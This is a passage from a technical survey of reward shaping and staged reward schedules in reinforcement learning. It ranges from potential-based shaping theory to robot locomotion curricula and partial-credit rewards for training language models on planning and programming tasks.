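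In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake and showed that the agent has to undo the *current* potential. They demonstrated this on a four-cell grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The corrected method settled on the shortest path, while the original never did, even when they made the agent explore more. But the correction also removed the benefit of shaping. When the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Its potential for the recommended actions kept falling during training, so undoing the latest potential took away more reward than the earlier shaping had added.

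Their replacement, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), doesn't touch the reward. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward and learns a separate value function Φ from the advice. It then picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The minus sign is needed because this Φ adds up the advice with its sign reversed. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. In the four-cell grid, PIES found the shortest path despite the bad advice. With good advice, it beat an unaided learner on a 20-by-20 grid and at balancing a pole on a moving cart. But Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit each case, which isn't possible without knowing whether the advice is good. In the small grid they used 5 for the bad advice, so that it faded quickly, and 50 for the good advice.

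PIES is also safe for a different reason than potential-based shaping, which never makes a worse policy look better at any point in training. PIES lets the advice mislead the agent at first and relies on training after ξ reaches zero to correct the resulting errors. Whether it does is a question of path dependence, which the proof doesn't settle for a learner with a limited amount of training.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested the idea on a much harder problem, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which agents almost never reach a reward by chance. Researchers usually give agents in this game a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Forbes and colleagues adapted PIES to multiply this bonus by a weight that fell to zero halfway through training. The agents did well early on, but their scores dropped fast as the weight approached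 zero and never recovered. From the halfway point they were training on the correct reward, the task reward alone, but it was probably too rare to maintain what they had learned with the bonus. Forbes and colleagues tried only one rate of decay, so a gentler schedule might have done better.

Methods that turned the bonus into a potential also performed poorly. Agents trained with one of them never scored. That method lets the agent keep its bonuses until the end of the episode and then subtracts them all. Because of discounting, the amount subtracted has to grow with the delay. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a penalty of about 23,000 on the thousandth.

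Forbes and colleagues propose an alternative, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), which changes the bonus only where it would reverse the agent's choice. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. If an action looks worse than the agent's usual behaviour on task reward alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep it looking worse overall. If the action looks at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep it looking at least as good overall. The total bonus may depend on what the agent does, which no potential-based method allows, and the agent can keep receiving it throughout training.

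All three versions beat PIES in the game. The best one introduced the corrections gradually, because the agent's estimates are poor at the beginning, and it also beat the plain novelty bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). This evidence is decent but not overwhelming, since it comes from one game and several variants were tried. The proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training will not end in a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. An agent stuck in early habits might well violate the second assumption.

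### Where the guarantees stop

All these theorems are about which policies are best. They don't guarantee that a learner will find one, or predict how quickly it will. The gap between the theory and the results of training is wider with the methods that large projects use.

A neural network has no separate entry for each state. An update in one state changes the estimates in others, so Wiewiora's two learners would soon differ. Bahrpeyma notes that adding a constant to the potential, which in theory should make no difference, measurably changes how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning. If the potential changes during training, the network's learning targets change too, and Devlin and Kudenko's theorem doesn't cover how that affects the network's learning.

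Many methods store past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from them again later. When the potential changes, the stored shaping rewards become out of date, and updating them incorrectly can be worse than leaving them alone. Suppose the buffer holds a step from cell 7 to cell 8, and the designer has since doubled every potential. The shaping reward for this step was 1.2 and should now be 2.4. A program that uses the new potential for cell 8 but the old one for cell 7 gets −0.6, which punishes a step in the right direction. In their work with image comparisons, Müller and Kudenko recompute the shaping rewards in the buffer after each change to the potential. Bahrpeyma considers this kind of full recomputation sound at any given moment, because all the rewards then come from one fixed potential. But the learner faces a new problem after each change, and nobody has shown in general how well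 it learns across a series of changes.

Programs also rescale rewards before learning from them. Dividing every reward by the same positive number leaves the goal unchanged, but dividing by a number that changes during an episode causes the same problem as a changing β. Subtracting a running average is riskier because it shifts the reward at every step by a constant. If the task can end early, that shift can reward the agent for finishing sooner or for stalling.

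*Clipping*, which cuts off any reward above a set limit, can destroy the guarantee. With minus the distance to the door as the potential, an agent 20 cells away earns 2.9 for a step forward and 1.1 for a step back. If the program clips rewards at 1, both steps earn 1. The agent can then pace back and forth at that distance for a discounted total of 10, while walking to the door earns less than 9. Even before clipping, the step back earns a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential gives some moves a reward of the wrong sign. A negative potential, like this one, can reward small moves in the wrong direction, and a positive potential can penalize small moves in the right direction.

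GRPO, a method for training language models, compares several answers to the same question, and potential-based shaping can cancel out in that comparison. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end of each answer, the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every answer in the group. Subtracting the group's average removes that total. Shaping of this kind therefore can't harm training, and it can help only if the method gives credit to individual steps.

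In the two-door corridor from the first section (start in cell 5, 2 for the left door, 1 for the right), training can go wrong even though a guarantee holds. Let the potential be minus the distance to the right door, and zero at both doors, as Grześ requires. Shaping then adds 5 to the return whichever door the agent chooses, so the left door remains the better choice. But the timing is very different. Going right earns between 1.0 and 1.4 in shaping reward at every step, while going left earns slightly negative shaping rewards on the first four steps and 9 on the fifth, on top of the door's own reward. A policy-gradient learner whose value estimates all start at zero will at first wrongly treat these shaping rewards as advantages, and so make steps to the right more likely. If that tendency becomes strong before its estimates improve, it will almost never reach the left door and receive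 the compensating 9.

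## Does training the rough behaviour first and the details later work in robots and games?

Training the rough behaviour first often works. Engineers have used this approach to train robots that trot, run and get up off the floor. In the best-controlled comparison, agents that learned a task before penalties were added did better than agents trained on the full reward from the start, especially when the penalties were heavy. But these experiments rarely tried the same stages in a different order, so they are stronger evidence that including the early stage helps than that it has to come early.

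Most of these schedules leave out part of the task reward at first, such as the penalties for jerky movement or wasted energy, and restore it later. The theorems on potential-based shaping don't cover this. The agent ends up training on the complete task reward, but the theory doesn't establish whether an agent that starts from the rough behaviour will find a good policy for it.

### Ways to change a reward during training

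Most schedules multiply part of the reward by a weight that depends on how far training has gone. To fade out a shaping reward over T updates, a designer can lower its weight β along a straight line:

$$\beta(t) = \max\left(1 - \frac{t}{T},\; 0\right)$$

A cosine schedule follows a curve that is flat at both ends:

$$\beta(t) = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\text{init}} - \beta_{\min})\,\frac{1 + \cos(\pi t / T)}{2}$$

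If the weight falls from 1 to 0, a cosine schedule is still at 0.85 a quarter of the way through, while a linear one is at 0.75. *PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026), a study of chip design, uses the cosine schedule partly because it keeps the weight higher early on and partly because it avoids an abrupt end.

For penalties, the weight rises instead. Write the reward as

$$R = R_{\text{success}} + k\,R_{\text{penalty}}$$

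where k starts low and climbs to 1. A switch between two stages is the extreme case, in which k is 0 up to some moment and 1 afterwards.

These weights can also depend on the learner. According to Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Leyendecker and colleagues trained a robot for assembly work by raising the weights on its constraints as it got better at the task. A simple rule of this kind would be

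$$k \leftarrow \min(k + \delta,\; 1) \quad \text{whenever the recent success rate exceeds } p$$

A slow learner then gets more time before the penalties start. The drawback is that an agent that never reaches the success rate p never receives the full penalties.

Finally, a second optimiser can choose the weights. Hu and colleagues proposed this in 2020 for shaping rewards. One learner trains on the shaped reward, while another adjusts the weight z of the shaping so that the first does as well as possible on the task reward alone:

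$$\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_z}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_z = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (R_t + z F_t)\Big]$$

If the shaping reward F starts to mislead the first learner, the second learner benefits from lowering z. Training therefore sets the schedule, so the designer doesn't have to. This is difficult because the second learner has to estimate how changing z would affect the first learner's policy while that policy is still changing.

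### Penalties that grow

Suppose a walking robot gets a reward for moving forward and a penalty for effort. At first it can only flail, which earns 0.15 per step for a little forward progress but incurs a penalty of 0.30. Standing still earns 0, so the robot learns to stand still. If the penalty is cut to three tenths of its strength, or 0.09, flailing earns a net reward of 0.06, so the robot learns to move. Once it has a good gait that earns 1 per step, walking is still better than standing still under the full 0.30 penalty.

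The full reward ranks the good gait far above standing, but the first small steps away from standing all lose reward.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, described this problem and used a growing penalty to avoid it. They trained controllers in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a dog, and then ran them on the real machine. Low penalties on the force and speed of the joints gave unnatural movement, and high ones gave a robot that stood still. So they multiplied every cost except the one for the objective itself by a factor k, which started at 0.3 and changed after each update by the rule

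$$k \leftarrow k^{0.997}$$

After j updates, the factor is 0.3 raised to the power 0.997^j. It passes 0.5 after about 184 updates and 0.9 after about 811, then approaches 1. They advise choosing the starting value by watching the first hundred updates to see whether the robot tends to stand still.

With the resulting controllers, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, against a previous record of 1.2, and a separately trained controller turned it upright from all nine fallen poses in the test. But these results are weak evidence about the schedule. Hwangbo and colleagues compared their controllers with existing ones and with ones trained on other models of the robot's motors. They did not compare growing penalties with fixed ones over the same amount of training, or try another order. The same factor k also scaled the disturbances the robot met in training, so the environment got harder as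 the penalties grew. Hwangbo and colleagues suspected that many other rising curves for k would have worked about as well.

### Two stages with the same ending

Freitag and colleagues ran the comparison that the ANYmal work lacks. They took 15 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run or swinging up a pole on a cart, and added a penalty for large actions. One group of agents trained on the full reward for two million steps. The other group trained for the same total number of steps, but started with the original reward and switched to the full reward once they met a criterion for having learned the task. They ran each setting four times.

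With no penalty, the two groups did about equally well. The two-stage agents' advantage grew as the penalty got heavier. In finger spin, where a simulated finger has to keep an object turning, agents trained on the full reward throughout got stuck saving effort and never learned to turn the object. The two-stage agents learned to turn it and kept doing so after the penalty was added. The early stage made little difference in balancing a pole, because that task needs small actions anyway. It made no difference in tasks that the agents couldn't learn even without a penalty.

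Both groups ended training on the same reward function, and the two-stage agents did better despite training on it for fewer steps. They typically switched to it after about 300,000 steps, or 15% of training, in the walker and finger tasks, and after about 120,000 in the pole swing-up. So a short early stage affected behaviour through more than 1.5 million further steps, although longer training might have closed the gap.

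In three of the tasks, Freitag and colleagues also either reset the agent's networks at the switch or emptied its replay buffer. Emptying the buffer hardly affected performance, but resetting the networks hurt it badly, even though the new networks could learn from a buffer full of steps collected in the first stage. The reset agents had lost at most about 15% of their training steps, which seems too little to explain the damage. The benefit carried over mostly through the trained networks, probably because agents that already knew the task kept visiting situations where the reward was high.

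The next test used a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting anything while keeping to a set speed, staying near a planned path and driving smoothly. With one million steps for every agent, the two-stage versions again beat the one-stage versions, mainly by reaching the goal more often. Both versions scored similarly on the constraints.

Neither experiment reversed the stages. The wheeled-robot experiment did test other parts of the reward in the first stage, and the terms for reaching the goal reportedly worked best. That counts in favour of learning the task first, since not just any first stage would have done as well.

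Training in stages doesn't always help. Freitag and colleagues cite work by Pathare and colleagues, who added reward terms in three stages to make a task gradually more realistic and found the schedule largely ineffective. The balancing task suggests a possible explanation: delaying the later terms helps only if they would otherwise stop the agent from learning the task.

### Finding a motion, then cleaning it up

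He, Dong and colleagues (2025) also used two stages in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, but they passed something different between the stages. Their robot, the Unitree G1, has to stand up after a fall, which is hard to learn because progress isn't steady. The torso may have to tilt down for seconds before it can come up.

In the first stage, a policy learns to get up in simulation with almost no limits on force or smoothness. It finds a motion that takes less than a second and would be unsafe on a real robot. In the second stage, another policy earns reward for following a recording of this motion slowed to eight seconds, with strong penalties for rough or violent movement. *Learning to Get Up* (Tao et al., 2022) had used a similar last stage, in which animated characters learned to imitate slowed-down versions of their own earlier movements.

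The final policy got up from its back in 95.3% of simulated trials. On the real robot, it succeeded in 78.3% of trials across six kinds of ground, including snow and a grassy slope, against 41.7% for the manufacturer's controller. For comparison, He and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation with the rewards from Tao and colleagues. Its actions were nearly ten times as jerky, and it kept jumping after it had stood up. But it got up from its back almost as often, in 92.6% of trials, so success rates alone would show little benefit from the second stage.

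A policy trained in one stage, with all the rewards and penalties together, never learned to get up. He et al. blame the strict penalties, and they may be right, but the comparison changed several things at once. The one-stage policy had to start from random poses and use the robot's full collision shape, while the first-stage policy started from a standard pose with a simplified shape. The one-stage policy also had no recording to follow. The learning curves cover about five billion simulated steps, but they don't make clear whether the two methods had equal training. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the order of the rewards from the effects of the easier start and the recording.

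In this method, the early stage affects the later one through the recording, which becomes part of the later reward. The second policy doesn't need to have gone through the first stage. He et al. mention parallel work in which the same kind of robot learned to get up by following a recording of a person's motion. Success with this kind of method is therefore poor evidence that early rewards have lasting effects on a network.

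The recording can still limit the result. If the first stage finds a motion that only works with violent force, the second may have no gentle way to copy it. They name this as a risk, though it didn't happen in their experiments. They suggest the weak penalties they kept in the first stage and the slower pace of the second may have prevented it.

### Fading out a dense reward

In games, the usual schedule takes away help instead of adding penalties. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to compete at sumo wrestling, penalty kicks and two running games. Winning earned 1,000 and losing cost 1,000. An agent that can't yet stand has almost no chance of winning by accident, so they began with a dense reward s for skills such as walking and staying upright, and exchanged it step by step for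 the result of the contest, R:

$$r = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha) R$$

The agent received the dense reward s at every step and the reward R only at the end of each episode. The weight α on s fell from 1 to 0 over the first 500 updates, or 1,000 for penalty kicks, so the dense reward was present for only about 10–15% of training.

To test whether fading out the dense reward helped, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents on the sum of both rewards throughout. They made the two kinds of agent play each other at various points in training, 800 games at a time. The agents whose dense reward had faded won clearly more often. In sumo, the agents that kept the dense reward only stood and moved to the middle of the ring. In penalty kicks, their kicker carried the ball towards the goal with its body, which a well-trained defender could easily stop.

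The size of the dense reward explains much of this. A humanoid wrestler earned 5 for every step it stayed upright, so 200 steps of standing were worth as much as a win, before discounting. The agents with constant dense reward learned a sensible policy for that reward, but the reward no longer matched winning the game. This experiment shows that the dense reward has to be removed at some point, but not that an agent's history matters, because the two groups were still training on different rewards when they met. Bansal and colleagues found the dense reward crucial for getting started, but they did not try introducing it late.

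*CompetEvo* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same formula for fighters whose bodies and tactics both change during training. After about 100 rounds of practice in basic movement, the dense reward falls linearly to zero at round 1,000. Sumo training lasts up to 2,000 rounds, so the fighters can spend half of it training on the result alone. Training for the running game ends at round 1,000, so those agents never train on the task reward alone. The paper's tests compare evolved bodies with fixed ones after equal training, so they don't measure how much either schedule helped.

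Huang and colleagues do report one suggestive case, in which a spider-like agent trained without the warm-up learned to win the running game by jumping over its opponent. They wanted fighters that made contact, so they used the early reward to keep the agents close to the ground. If the observation holds up, an early stage can affect which solution an agent learns, as well as whether it learns one.

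Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Connectivity to Rewards*, compared several schedules directly. Their agent has two levels, one that picks intermediate goals and one that tries to reach them. During training it builds a map of which states lead to which others, and a model based on this map supplies the dense reward. The weight on that reward stays at zero during a warm-up, rises linearly to 1, holds there, then falls back to zero.

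On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, agents given the dense reward at full strength from the first episode learned more slowly than agents under the other schedules. Agents whose dense reward stayed high to the end did worse than those whose dense reward faded. Zhang and colleagues averaged ten runs and measured the schedules over the same episodes, so the comparison is fair, but it covers only one task and one underlying method, and they report the results only as curves.

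The late fade helps for the same reason as in sumo: this dense reward isn't potential-based, so it can favour the wrong policy for as long as it lasts. The slow start probably helps more because the map covers little of the environment early in training, which makes the dense reward unreliable when the agent would depend on it most. An accurate dense reward might well have been useful from the beginning.

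In one case in Yang's chip-design study, fading a weight on a cosine schedule had no advantage over holding it constant at 0.1. The agent was placing 452 large blocks on a chip during a fine-tuning run of 100 epochs (passes of training). This is weak evidence against schedules, because Yang gives no figures for the comparison and the weight applied to a term that directly raised the probability of some actions without changing the reward. A weight of 0.1 is also small, and 100 epochs leave little time for a schedule to take effect.

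In a second task, Yang did fade a shaping reward, over 200 epochs. The agent placed capacitors that steady a chip's power supply, and shaping improved its score from −15.70 to −17.40, where lower is better. But both agents in that comparison came from a single seed, and the one without shaping never had a dense reward, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of the schedule. There was a good reason to fade the reward, because the potential of the finished layout isn't zero, which is the problem Grześ identified.

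### The opposite order

Some researchers start with the sparse reward and add the dense one later. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) takes the idea from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. In the first stage, the agent earns reward only when it comes within a set distance of the goal. Later stages add a potential-based reward for getting closer. The free exploration is meant to teach the agent about its surroundings before the dense reward draws it along one route.

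An earlier paper on the same idea, *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2024), compares agents that moved from sparse to dense reward with agents that had dense reward throughout. In three simulated warehouse tasks, measured over the same time steps, one version of the sparse-to-dense schedule was among the best performers. But both kinds of agent varied greatly between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. On a task with a robot arm, the sparse-to-dense agents pulled ahead only late in training. This comparison shows what an early sparse stage adds, but testing the effect of order would also require agents trained with the same two stages in reverse.

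These results are compatible with the sumo results because the agents face different problems. A humanoid that can't stand will learn nothing from a reward for winning, so it needs the dense reward first. A sparse first stage is only useful if the agent sometimes reaches the goal without help.

The corridor with two doors is such a case. An agent that moves at random reaches each door about half the time, so under the task reward alone it soon learns that the left door gives more reward. If the designer adds the potential that favours steps to the right only after this, the agent already expects more reward from going left. A dense reward that points towards the best door, by contrast, does no harm early on. The right order therefore depends on whether the agent can find the goal unaided and how much the designer trusts the dense reward.

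### When to switch, and what happens to the value estimates

If the switch comes before the agent has learned the task, the penalties can still stop it from learning, but a late switch leaves little training for the details. Freitag and colleagues tried switching after an eighth, a third and a half of training in three tasks, and all three times worked better than having no first stage. The exact time hardly mattered in the pole swing-up. In the running task, switching by their automatic rule worked better than switching at the fixed times.

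The rule in effect switches to the full reward once the agent's own estimate of the return from its policy's actions has stayed above a threshold for 20,000 steps. This allows a longer first stage for hard tasks, but the threshold has to be chosen carefully. Freitag and colleagues set it at 50 for two learning methods, one with γ = 0.999 and the other with γ = 0.99. Because the reward is at most 1 per step, returns can't exceed 1,000 for the first method or 100 for the second, so 50 is a low threshold for the first and a high one for the second. Some runs, in which the agent had failed to learn the task, never crossed the threshold and so never trained on the full reward.

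On the wheeled robot, one method switched stages after about 477,000 steps and the other after about 170,000. The method that switched later reached the goal more often, which Freitag and colleagues take as a hint that switching later might help. But that method also did better when neither had a first stage, so the timing may have had little to do with it.

Whenever the switch comes, it makes the agent's value estimates wrong. They predict returns under the old reward, and the agent is now earning the new one. Suppose the new penalties cost 0.2 per step on average and γ is 0.99. The first round of updates lowers each estimate by 0.2, the next by a further 0.2γ, and so on, until the total correction is

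$$0.2\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.2}{1-\gamma} = 20$$

After 100 rounds the estimates have fallen by about 12.7, nearly two thirds of the full correction. With γ = 0.999 the full correction is 200, and 100 rounds complete only about a tenth of it.

When the reward changes, the agent's old value estimates serve as starting guesses for the new reward, so Wiewiora's account of initial values applies. An error that was the same for every action would not harm a learner that only compares actions, but the agent first corrects its estimates of the actions it takes, so the errors become uneven. If the new reward adds a penalty, the guesses are too high, and the agent may abandon a good habit for a while to test the alternatives. The agent may test them less after a new bonus, because the guesses are then too low.

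A policy-gradient learner has a related problem because it measures each action's advantage against the estimated value of the state. When that estimate is too high, even good actions seem worse than expected and become less likely. Subtracting the average advantage across a batch of experience removes the part of the error that all states share, but not the rest.

This may partly explain why Freitag and colleagues saw some successful policies get worse in the second stage, though they did not investigate the cause. Their replay buffer stores each step with both the early reward and the full one, so after the switch the agent can relearn from its old experience using the full reward, but the value network still has to adjust to the change.

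A gradual schedule gives the value estimates time to adjust to the new reward. Under the rule for ANYmal, the factor on the penalties never rises by more than about 0.0011 in one update, so the estimates never lag far behind. But the agent spends most of its training on rewards that are slightly wrong. Freitag and colleagues varied the time of the switch but kept it sudden, and they leave smoother switches to future work. A designer who wants a sudden switch could also freeze the policy afterwards and update only the value estimates until they fit the new reward.

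## How are rewards scheduled when language models are trained?

Reward schedules for language models usually start by giving partial credit and later reward only complete success. They help most when the model almost never succeeds at first. When it already succeeds some of the time, these schedules have done about as well as a constant reward, and occasionally worse. Other schedules add a reward for style or brevity late in training, or withdraw a teacher model's guidance.

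### When every answer fails

As the first section explained, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. If each answer succeeds with probability p, a group of G answers contains both a success and a failure with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With groups of eight answers, the chance of a mixed group is 57% when p is 10%, 8% when p is 1%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. Larger groups raise this chance but take a lot more compute. When p is 0.1%, even 64 answers per question would give a mixed group only 6% of the time.

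Partial credit gives failed answers different rewards. For a program it can be the share of tests passed, and for a plan the share of constraints met. Partial credit is harder to assign in mathematics because it requires judging the intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to do this. People can label each step, or a program can complete the solution many times from that step and count how often it reaches the right answer. The second way is cheaper, but its labels are often worse.

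Gradually lowering the weight on partial credit may not gradually weaken its effect. When every answer in a group fails, GRPO's rescaling can cancel the weight, as it did in Wang's household tasks. Partial credit then keeps its full effect on that group until the weight reaches zero.

### Partial credit for travel plans

Two groups have compared staged and constant rewards on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans a trip. A typical request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for under $1,400. The model uses search tools to look up flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary. The itinerary passes only if it meets every constraint in the request, such as the budget, and every common-sense constraint, such as not repeating a restaurant.

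Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, built a reward from five terms:

$$r = r_{\text{schema}}\,(\lambda_1 c + \lambda_2 h + \lambda_3 C + \lambda_4 H + \lambda_5 P)$$

Here c is the fraction of common-sense constraints the plan meets, and h is the fraction of the user's constraints it meets. C is 1 if the plan meets all the common-sense constraints and 0 otherwise, and H is the equivalent for the user's constraints. P, the task reward, is 1 only if C and H are both 1. The factor in front is 1 if the plan has the required format and 0 otherwise, so a badly formatted plan gets no reward.

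The weights λ change in three stages. The last two columns of this table show the reward for a plan that violates one of eight common-sense constraints but meets all of the user's constraints, and the reward for a plan that passes.

| Stage | λ₁ to λ₅ | One constraint missed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.875 | 5 |
| 2 (by category) | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 (sparse) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

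Zhu and colleagues point out that all three stages have the same optimal policy. This is true if the model can learn to pass every time, because a passing plan gets the highest reward at every stage. But imperfect policies can rank differently from stage to stage. Under the dense reward, a model that always misses one constraint averages 2.875, while a model that passes a fifth of the time and otherwise gets the format wrong averages 1. Under the task reward, the first model averages 0 and the second 0.2, so their order is reversed. Potential-based shaping would have preserved the task reward's ranking as well as the optimal policy.

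Zhu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 180 requests for 500 steps. They ran each setting five times. The 8B model spent 100 steps on the dense reward, 300 on the category reward and 100 on the sparse one. For the 32B model the split was 50, 350 and 100. These are the average percentages of test requests for which the final plan passed:

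| Model | Dense throughout | Category throughout | Sparse throughout | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 39.9 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 27.1 |
| 32B | 42.3 | 44.1 | 44.3 | 47.0 |

Before training, the 8B model never produced a valid itinerary, so it had nothing to learn from under the sparse reward, and all five runs failed. The 32B model started with a pass rate of 0.6%. If all requests were equally hard, about one in 21 groups of eight attempts would contain a success, which was evidently enough to learn from.

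When the 8B model trained on the category reward from the start, three of the five runs collapsed. The average was about twice as high with a staged reward, which began with 100 steps of dense reward. It was higher still when the model kept the dense reward for all 500 steps, even though it never trained on the task reward alone. The size of that last gap is uncertain because the 95% interval on the staged average is ±12.6 points. A schedule that waited for the model to reach a certain pass rate might have avoided ending the dense stage too early. At 32B, the staged reward had the highest average, but the differences were not statistically significant.

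Longer training on the constant dense reward produced the highest scores, 56.4% for the 8B model and 56.9% for the 32B model. Zhu and colleagues did not extend the staged runs in the same way.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, made a similar comparison with smaller Qwen2.5 models. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,198 successful examples from a stronger one. Then they trained it on 1,000 synthetic requests, five times over, changing only the reward. The staged version used the dense reward for two passes through the requests, the category reward for two and the sparse reward for the last. They also tested the models on seven sets of factual questions, where the only tool was a Wikipedia search. All the figures are percentages:

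| Test and model | Before RL | Dense | Category | Sparse | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, 1.5B | 6.9 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Travel, 3B | 12.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| Travel, 7B | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.0 |
| Questions, 1.5B | 11.5 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Questions, 3B | 30.7 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| Questions, 7B | 41.9 | 36.7 | 42.9 | 38.7 | 41.1 |

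Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards and larger ones do better with a dense reward. The evidence for the claim about small models is weak. The staged reward led by 1.1 points at 1.5B and 1.7 points at 3B, but with 1,000 test requests, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of requests alone. The table also gives only one score per setting, with no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. At 7B the staged reward came last, 5.8 points behind the dense one. That gap is harder to attribute to the choice of requests, but it could still reflect variation between runs.

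The two studies disagree about size, since staging hurt the smaller model in one and the largest model in the other. But the models' initial success rates differed more than their sizes. After fine-tuning, even the 1.5B model passed 6.9% of the time. At that rate, a group of eight attempts would include both passes and failures about 44% of the time if all requests were equally hard. The 1.5B model learned well from the sparse reward alone, while the 8B model in *Planner-R1*, which started from zero, learned nothing from it. The initial success rate therefore seems a better guide than parameter count to whether a model needs partial credit.

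On the factual questions, the 7B model's score fell from 41.9% to 36.7% with the dense reward, so five passes of detailed credit for travel plans apparently weakened its general search skill somewhat. The staged model began with the same dense reward but finished at 41.1%. Either the later stages reversed the damage or two passes with the dense reward were too few to cause much. At 1.5B, however, the staged model did worst on these questions and the constant dense reward did much better, so staging had no consistent advantage.

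### Does reward training add behaviour or select it?

Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning only makes a language model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally, while others argue that it can teach the model something new. If partial credit can take a model from never succeeding to succeeding reliably, that bears on this dispute.

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50% because the model no longer solves the second problem. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Yue and colleagues that found a milder version of this pattern. Trained models did better with few attempts, but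 base models did as well or better with many. Fang Wu and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for the same limit. By contrast, Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training extended what a model could do on letter puzzles where the base model was weak.

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called DELTA to test the question on problems that no model could have seen before. One set of puzzles comes from Manufactoria, an old browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, for which the researchers invented a small programming language. In the HAS family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

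Neither of the two reward rules worked when kept the same throughout training. Rewarding only programs that passed every test gave the model nothing to learn from. Rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. A wrong program can pass many of these tests, perhaps because each test has only two outcomes, accept or reject.

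Using the two rewards in sequence did work. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for the share of tests passed, as a warm-up, then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The long wait is plausible because the model wrote 768 programs per step, so at a success rate of one in 10,000 it would produce a correct one only about every 13 steps. The warm-up only had to make correct programs frequent enough for the second stage to find and reinforce them.

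This is the clearest case of a staged reward outperforming each of its parts used alone, but staging was not always sufficient or necessary. On a harder family, PREPEND, the partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. On an easier one, REGEX, the base model already succeeded occasionally, and the warm-up made learning faster and steadier but was not essential. On programs that simulate bouncing balls, where the base model also had some initial success, full-correctness reward alone produced a sudden improvement after about 200 steps.

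Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with easier puzzles, which is a curriculum rather than a reward schedule. All the models began with basic families and ended with HAS. In between, some trained on REGEX puzzles, which like HAS involve finding patterns in a tape, and others trained on COMPR puzzles, which treat the tape as a number and compare it with a threshold. The two middle stages were about equally hard, but only the models trained on REGEX went on to master HAS. So the content of an early stage can determine whether a later one succeeds, at least within the length of these runs.

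Whether HAS counts as new behaviour depends on how rare a behaviour must be to count as absent. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts is still compatible with an average success rate of around one in 4,000. The sceptics could say that the warm-up raised a tiny probability and the second stage then selected for the behaviour. But for practical purposes, a model that needs thousands of attempts per puzzle can't solve the puzzle, and rewarding only full correctness would not have changed that.

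In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (August 2026) trained models to produce a line from the film *Forrest Gump*, rewarding only the complete line, and varied the models' starting probability of producing it. A model that began at 3.5% reached 99.9%, one that began at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that began at 0.3% reached 0.7%. Models that never produced the line at the start never learned it.

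Clay and colleagues then gave the model that began with a 0.5% success rate credit for how close its text was to the line, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. Its success rate rose to nearly 50%. But for a model that had already learned the line through earlier fine-tuning, this dense reward worked less well than the sparse one. A version with one wrong letter scores almost as high as the exact line, so the model gains little reward by correcting it. This is a good reason to switch to the sparse reward once the model is close, although Clay and colleagues kept each reward constant.

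Their other task was a single competition problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. Another language model judged the reasoning and gave increasing credit for each of five steps towards the solution:

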